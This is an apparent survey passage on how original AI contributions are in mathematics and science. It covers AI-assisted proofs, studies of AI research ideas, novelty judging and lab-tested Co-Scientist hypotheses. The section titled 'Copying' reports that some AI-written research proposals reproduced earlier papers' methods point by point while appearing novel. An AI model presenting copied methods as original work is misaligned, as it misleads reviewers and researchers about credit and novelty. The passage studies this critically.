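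Alpöge's steering seems to have mattered too. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed to prove it but found another new result about the zeta function. The comparison is rough, since Claude may have improved in the meantime. Torres cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Claude's proof was also partly inspired by the work of OpenAI's AI. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a Stepanov-style result and ends with the finished proof on 16 November.

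### Why the length hides what is new

To decide whether a proof contains a new idea, a specialist has to compare its steps with the literature. That was impossible for the original version of the proof discussed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The paper reports that Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude soon rewrote it as a much shorter proof of the same theorems, which they posted in two editions on 25 November.

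| Version | Lines of Lean | Reading time at 1,000 lines a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17 million | 47 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 10 months |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 11 weeks |

More than 98% of the proof's original lines were evidently unnecessary, so its original length is a poor measure of how much new mathematics it contains. Alpöge had expected the proof to become much simpler, and the simplification took five days.

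Even the short versions are probably mostly old mathematics. The original depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to prove any known theorem it uses that Mathlib lacks. Tao's first impression was that it draws on "the full power" of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta, said it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Someone reading line by line would spend much of the time on theorems that specialists already know, and no label marks where the new material begins.

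Specialists have started to add those labels. Rubinstein, working with Claude, Codex and Gemini, drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. It also reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof in Cambridge by Jack Thorne, an expert on the Langlands program, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

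These efforts should gradually make the novelty easier to judge. The long chain of theta lifts will look like a real discovery if later, shorter proofs all need it or if number theorists start using such chains on other problems, but it will look clever and roundabout if shorter proofs work without it.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it, as Vakil noted in an update, so mathematicians could follow Masullo's ideas but not rely on them. They could rely on Alpöge's proof within a day, though understanding it may take years.

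### Whether the proofs refute the recombination claim

Solving a hard problem doesn't by itself show that an AI model had new ideas, because the solution may join known tools, which Boden would call combination. Some people think results like these do refute the claim that AI models only recombine old ideas, and their best argument is about difficulty. Sceptics could say of earlier successes that AI had solved famous problems that happened to be easier than they looked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. Just before a proof appeared, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one around 2035. This answers the charge that AI solves only easy problems.

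The Navier–Stokes proofs fit the recombination claim fairly well. People had already published the strategy of adding ever finer ripples, and experts expected the self-similar approach to work. The Riemann proof fits in part, because it uses a lot of known number theory. The claim still describes much of what the models did, but the prediction that they would never produce anything important has failed badly.

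The related view that the models are doing exceptional search with known tools explains less than it seems to. AlphaEvolve's cycle of changes and scores is a search, and 10,000 agents working for 88 hours sounds like one. But if a proof requires 20 choices in a row, with 50 known techniques to choose from each time, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences, far too many to try. A successful system has to recognise promising routes early and abandon most of the others, which people call insight or good judgement when mathematicians do it. The models' success here is more surprising given their poor results on tests of research taste, though those tests covered AI research, where promising routes may be harder to recognise.

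In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left academia, argues that proving theorems was never the most important part of mathematics. Bessis's second-best theorem took only a few pages to prove and was easy to state once the right definitions existed. The hard part was sensing that "something like" that theorem should exist and finding a framework in which to express it. Bessis later used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem, and mathematicians gave the solution far more credit than the definition. On this view, AI could take over the work that wins mathematicians prizes while leaving the deepest part of the subject almost untouched.

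Bessis wrote this in April, before any of the Millennium results, but those results don't contradict it. People chose all three problems, and Alpöge supplied the simplified setting from which the Riemann proof was developed. Claude's earlier result about the zeta function is a partial exception, because nobody had asked for it and Claude found it while trying to do something else. Anthropic describes the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas, which is a more modest claim than inventing a concept.

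The distinction between proving and making concepts may be less sharp than Bessis suggests. A proof of several hundred thousand lines requires many new definitions, and some of Claude's may be useful elsewhere. But a system that can work through difficulties without finding the framework that makes them easy would also be likely to produce a very long proof. The rapid shortening supports both readings, since it shows that much of the length was only bad writing and that people and AI working together could find a better way to organise the argument.

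Unlike chess players, who can't choose the rules or the goal, mathematicians choose their definitions and questions all the time. People who compare mathematics with chess tend to overlook this. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's remark that the Navier–Stokes result is "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as many people say it has solved chess. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that producing proofs may stop being the bottleneck. If so, mathematicians will spend more time choosing and explaining, and whether AI can do that well will matter more.

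A definition or question from an AI system would answer Bessis if mathematicians went on to use it elsewhere, which is the usual sign of what Boden calls transformation. That can take years. In Bessis's own example, the preprint with the new definitions appeared in 2006, and the solution that used one of them was not published until 2015. An unnoticed concept in the Riemann proof could easily take as long to prove useful, though mathematicians now have AI to help them look for it.

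## Research ideas and hypotheses outside mathematics

Mathematicians may argue for years about how original the Riemann proof is, but they can be sure the theorem is true. Biologists can't check an AI system's hypothesis with a proof checker such as Lean, so evaluators use four substitutes, each of which is an incomplete test.

| Test | What evaluators do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert ratings | Experts score ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them | Whether the idea works |
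| Carrying the idea out | Researchers run the project and others review the results | Good ideas that the researchers carried out badly; samples are also small because the work is slow |
| Comparison with later papers | Evaluators check whether a model's ideas match work published afterwards | Good ideas that nobody has pursued yet |
| Laboratory experiments | Scientists measure whether a prediction holds | Whether the idea was new, and whether easier guesses would also have passed |

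None of these replaces a literature search, which should still come first.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers scored these and an AI system's ideas without knowing which were which. The system looked up relevant papers, drafted 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

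A year later, the same group tested whether the ideas led to good research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or the AI system. Each researcher wrote up the work as a short paper for blind review. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the scores changed between the proposal and the finished project.

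| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on effectiveness as proposals (6.00 to 4.83) but lower as finished projects (4.13 to 4.78). The final difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

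Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and they apparently guessed too generously for the AI ideas. The tournament may have made this worse. If its AI ranker and the human reviewers rated the same impressive-sounding proposals highly, choosing the best of thousands would select for ideas that sound better than they are, which is another form of the optimizer's curse. But these ideas date from 2024, and current models' ideas may hold up better.

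Much of the work in 2026 has used a cheaper test, checking ideas against papers published later. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 propose general laws about AI from literature available up to June 2025, then compared the laws' predictions with papers from the following six months. When they asked for accurate laws, an average of 90% of the relevant evidence supported the predictions. When they asked for novel laws, the average fell to 61%, or to 34% if the model proposed them without reading papers.

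The model also misjudged its novel laws. On average, it gave those based on papers a 76% chance of being true and those from memory a 67% chance. It was slightly underconfident about the safer laws. Later papers had tested only 16% of the novel laws based on papers, compared with 51% of the safer ones. Nobody knows whether the untested laws are ahead of current research or not worth testing.

### How close AI ideas stay to existing work

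Researchers measure how far an idea is from earlier work using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, using five agent designs and five language models. Each idea started from five related papers. The average distance between an idea and the centre of its five papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for human papers that later cited at least one of the five. The AI ideas were also closer to one another and to the centre of their research area than human papers in the same area were. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 produced the most tightly clustered ideas.

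Telling a model to be original didn't bring its ideas closer to what researchers did next. Agent Laboratory, a design that asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before", produced ideas at an average distance of 0.382 from the starting papers, close to the human figure. But those ideas covered only 25.0% of the keywords that were common in the field the following year. A single plain prompt produced ideas much closer to the starting papers, at 0.265, yet they covered 33.1% of the keywords.

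Part of the gap between AI and human distances comes from which human papers are counted. A paper can cite another in passing while working on something different, and counting such papers makes human researchers look more adventurous than they are. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, Aguilar Martín (2026) found a gap of 0.149 between older models' ideas and all papers that cited the source. The gap shrank to 0.048 when the comparison included only papers that continued the source's work. So AI ideas seem to stay closer to their sources, but probably by much less than Tang and Yang's figures indicate.

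In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that models and humans have, which bears more directly on the complaint that models only recombine existing work. They took 11,683 published papers, identified the earlier studies that had probably inspired each one, and gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

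These differences are large, but the prompt encouraged them. The models were told to identify gaps across the papers they were given, which favors ideas that combine those papers. The human authors had no such instruction and could draw on failed experiments, conversations and everything else they had read. A fairer test would include a prompt for another kind of idea, such as finding a hidden assumption or a better measurement.

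Using several models may not widen the range of ideas much. Tang and Yang found that ideas from different models in the same area were still more alike than human papers. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) reports that AI tends to miss certain areas of thought, that these gaps persisted across 66 models, and that having people work with AI didn't fill them.

### Copying

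*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) asked experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources, whereas blind reviewers usually assume that a proposal is honest work. The documents included ten showcase papers from a system called The AI Scientist and four proposals that Si and colleagues had made public. Seven documents (14%) scored 5, the worst score, meaning that the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point. Another five (10%) scored 4 because they borrowed much of their method from a few papers.

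How bad this is depends on how often equally suspicious experts would find copying in human proposals. But it does show that a proposal can get a high novelty rating simply because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it copies. The study also tried several automatic checks, including the commercial service Turnitin, and found them inadequate, which makes sense if a model has reworded a method instead of copying its sentences.

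### Ways to widen the search

One popular method is to plot existing work on an embedding map, choose an empty spot far from everything, and have a model turn that spot into an idea. Aguilar Martín tried this with computer games and research papers, giving the model descriptions of the items nearest the spot and a score for how close its text came to the spot. The model mostly wrote something resembling those items. When Aguilar Martín swapped in the neighbours of a different spot, the model's text moved towards the new neighbours.

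The distant spots on the map didn't correspond to any sensible text. Gaps between existing items were more promising, because a search could find coherent text that fitted them. But sparse regions didn't reliably grow faster than others, so a gap may be empty for a good reason.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to separate good gaps from bad ones. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. One model learned which blocks plausibly belong in the same paper, and gave each combination a coherence score C. Another learned which blocks researchers tend to use together, and gave a score U for how unlikely any existing group was to propose the combination. After putting both scores on a common scale, they ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three blocks by

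0.3 C + 0.7 U

A language model then turned each of the top 300 sets into a short proposal. These proposals were more varied than those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and human raters scored them about as highly as the best rival set.

Artiles and colleagues also trained the scores only on pre-2025 papers and used them to predict the combinations in 2025 papers. By selecting less than 1% of the possibilities, they found these combinations at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, the best figure was 3.24 times chance. If both rates held for a selection of exactly 1%, it would contain about 36% of all the combinations that appeared in 2025 but only about 3% of the strictly novel ones. The method somewhat improves the search for unusual ideas, but it can only recombine existing blocks.

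D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *The Value of Not Knowing* by removing knowledge. Newcomers sometimes make breakthroughs because they don't know how a field usually does things, so the team made models ignorant of one subject: dental hygiene, vaccination or one of two machine-learning methods. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that left the subject out. They made a 7-billion-parameter model forget the subject by training it for longer than usual on material that never mentioned it.

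Models with knowledge of the subject removed produced ideas that scored higher for novelty and usefulness than the ideas the same models produced with that knowledge intact. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the subject worked less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the role of mentor, then turned the rough ideas into concrete proposals. The team had to instruct it to follow each idea closely, because otherwise it replaced the unusual ones with conventional approaches.

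The result is intriguing but may not hold for frontier models, because small models know so little that losing one subject may not weaken them much. A frontier model that had never read about cancer might propose new treatments, or it might mostly rediscover existing ones such as chemotherapy. Training such a model to find out would be extremely expensive.

### Priced Guidance

The comparisons with later papers test whether a model's ideas match any published work. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) instead measures how much help a model needs to arrive at the central idea of a particular later paper.

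The test works like a game of Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which is given a summary of the target paper, picks an answer. If the first model assigned that answer a probability p, it counts as −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits. The questions continue until the first model submits an idea that a third model judges to be essentially the same as the paper's.

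In a simplified example, the target is ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it gives computer vision a probability of 30%. The guide picks computer vision, which adds 1.74 bits to the total. After two more answers, the total is 7.38 bits and the model proposes the right idea.

The cost gives a minimum for the model's chance of finding the idea without help. Suppose the model had no guide and drew each answer at random from its own probabilities. It would draw the same three answers with probability 2^(−7.38), or about 1 in 170, and would then reach the same idea. Other answers might lead there too, so its real chance is at least that high. In general, if K is the total cost, including a charge if the judge accepts the idea only some of the time,

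chance without help ≥ average of 2^(−K)

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after screening out papers that the models might have memorised. Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least information, a median of 69.9 bits, or about as much as 70 answers to evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra lowered the median to 55.8 bits, because different models did well on different papers.

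A score of 69.9 bits means that the model's chance of finding the idea unaided is at least about one in 10²¹. The true chance could be far higher, and any particular idea is unlikely in advance. A good researcher probably couldn't guess a colleague's next paper without a lot of hints either, but still has good ideas. The method is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is creative. Knowing how many bits human experts need would make the scores much easier to interpret.

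Predictable papers are also easier under this method, because a model that knows the trends in deep learning well will need fewer hints for a typical paper and should need more for a surprising one. A drop in the number of hints needed for the most surprising papers would therefore be better evidence of originality than a drop in the median across all papers.

### Whether AI can judge novelty

Many systems that generate ideas also use a language model to choose among them, so good ideas can be lost if the model judges poorly. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the novelty of machine-learning ideas from 1 to 5, given related earlier work. The models' ratings differed from the experts' by about one point on average, because the models nearly always chose a middling score. Five of the six didn't correctly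 identify any idea in the lowest or highest category, the ones a researcher most needs to recognise.

The models' written reasons were much better than their scores and covered most of the experts' points. As with stated confidence, probes of open models' hidden states gave better ratings than the models did, but even the best probe was often wrong.

Comparisons with later papers also give reason to doubt AI judges. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI-generated ideas with papers published afterwards. An AI judge rated ideas from a system that had looked up the literature no differently from ideas from one that hadn't, although the first system's ideas scored 2.5 times as high against the later papers. Ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to match later work less well (correlation −0.29). Poor judging may not fully explain this, since a truly original idea is less likely to match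 anything published soon afterwards. The test also used only one judge, the fairly small model Qwen3-32B.

Google's Co-Scientist, formerly called AI co-scientist, is a team of agents built on Gemini that proposes hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that the hypotheses' tournament ratings kept rising the longer the system ran. When experts ranked its output against that of three ordinary models on 11 problems, it came first with an average rank of 2.36. The average rank across four systems is always 2.5, so its lead was very small.

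An AI judge is useful for listing earlier work that resembles an idea, but its novelty score is not good enough to decide which ideas to fund. The near-chance results on TASTE suggest that its broader judgement of proposals is not good enough for that either.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage holds its DNA in a shell called a capsid and has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Bacteria contain mobile stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which build their own capsids and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to so many bacterial species, when phages usually infect only a few.

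The team found that the capsids take tails from different phages. According to HEAL Security's summary, structural studies confirmed this, and the resulting hybrid particles inject cf-PICI DNA into other species. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says the team had worked on the problem for most of a decade.

In 2024, before publishing any of this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts. The blog *ay ay ay ai* quotes Penadés as saying that the other four also made sense, and that the team was now working on one it had never thought of.

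The team had already published an important hint in a 2023 paper about how these elements take phage tails to spread, and Co-Scientist received that paper as background. According to a New Scientist article quoted by the forum user noggin scratcher, the team thought at the time that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

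Co-Scientist still had to connect tail-stealing to the spread between species, a link the team had missed at first. In Boden's terms, this was a combination that was new to the model but not to the world. The system may also have benefited from not starting from the team's assumption about where the tails came from, like the deliberately ignorant models. Running it again without the 2023 paper would show how much its answer depended on that paper.

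The team's experiments had confirmed the mechanism before Co-Scientist proposed it, so the system saved them no time on this discovery. Penadés also gave it a well-chosen question that he knew had an answer. The explanation the team had never thought of will be a better test of what the system can add, once experiments have checked it.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

The best-documented laboratory results of 2026 also come from Co-Scientist, and here the hypotheses came before the experiments. Gottweis and colleagues looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and for new ways to treat liver scarring.

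| Problem | What experts selected from | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, some with earlier evidence | 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for this use | A new ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | Top-ranked hypotheses | 3 | 2 |

"Worked" means a leukaemia drug slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish, or a liver drug reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning it. Six successes out of eleven is a good result, but the numbers are tiny. One success out of three is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. The study also needs a comparison group, such as drugs oncologists chose without the system or drugs picked at random from the same list, because plenty of drugs kill cancer cells in a dish.

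KIRA6, the only success among the new leukaemia candidates, looks weaker when the results are examined closely. The table shows the concentration needed to halve cell growth, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| Non-cancerous comparison cells | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

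Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the non-cancerous cells, but a dose of KIRA6 high enough to halve the growth of HL-60 or MOLM-13 would harm the non-cancerous cells more than the leukaemia cells. KIRA6 might suit one type of leukaemia. It was only partly new, because other researchers had already studied its target in this cancer. Binimetinib, the strongest of the first five drugs, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients.

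People set the problems, chose which candidates to test and ran the experiments. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the results as evidence for the particular hypotheses tested, not as the product of autonomous experiments or as proof that the drugs help patients. The experts' selection could have raised the success rate considerably, and the study doesn't show how the system would have done if it had chosen alone.

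### Systems that do more of the work

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave AI more independence by connecting language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports that the system proposes hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results with minimal human intervention. Yeast is a sensible place to start because it grows quickly and biologists know it well.

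In 2026, about 950 Claude agents run by Anthropic searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, notes that the company doesn't know what the system does. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the discovery soon became controversial. Finding an unusual pattern in a database is a contribution if nobody had noticed it before, but its importance depends on the results of later experiments.

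*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but that evidence for the full cycle, in which a system revises its hypotheses after seeing the results, is still often anecdotal. AlphaEvolve could test huge numbers of programs quickly, while a biology experiment may take weeks and produce ambiguous results. A system that can run only ten experiments has to choose them well, and models have so far been poor at that kind of judgement.

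Outsiders can check some claims without a laboratory. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited Kosmos, an AI scientist that analyses existing data, by comparing its radiation biology claims with simple null models, which show what chance alone would produce. Suppose a system reports that a certain gene predicts how cells respond to radiation. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen genes predict the response equally well, the finding means very little, however convincing the explanation.
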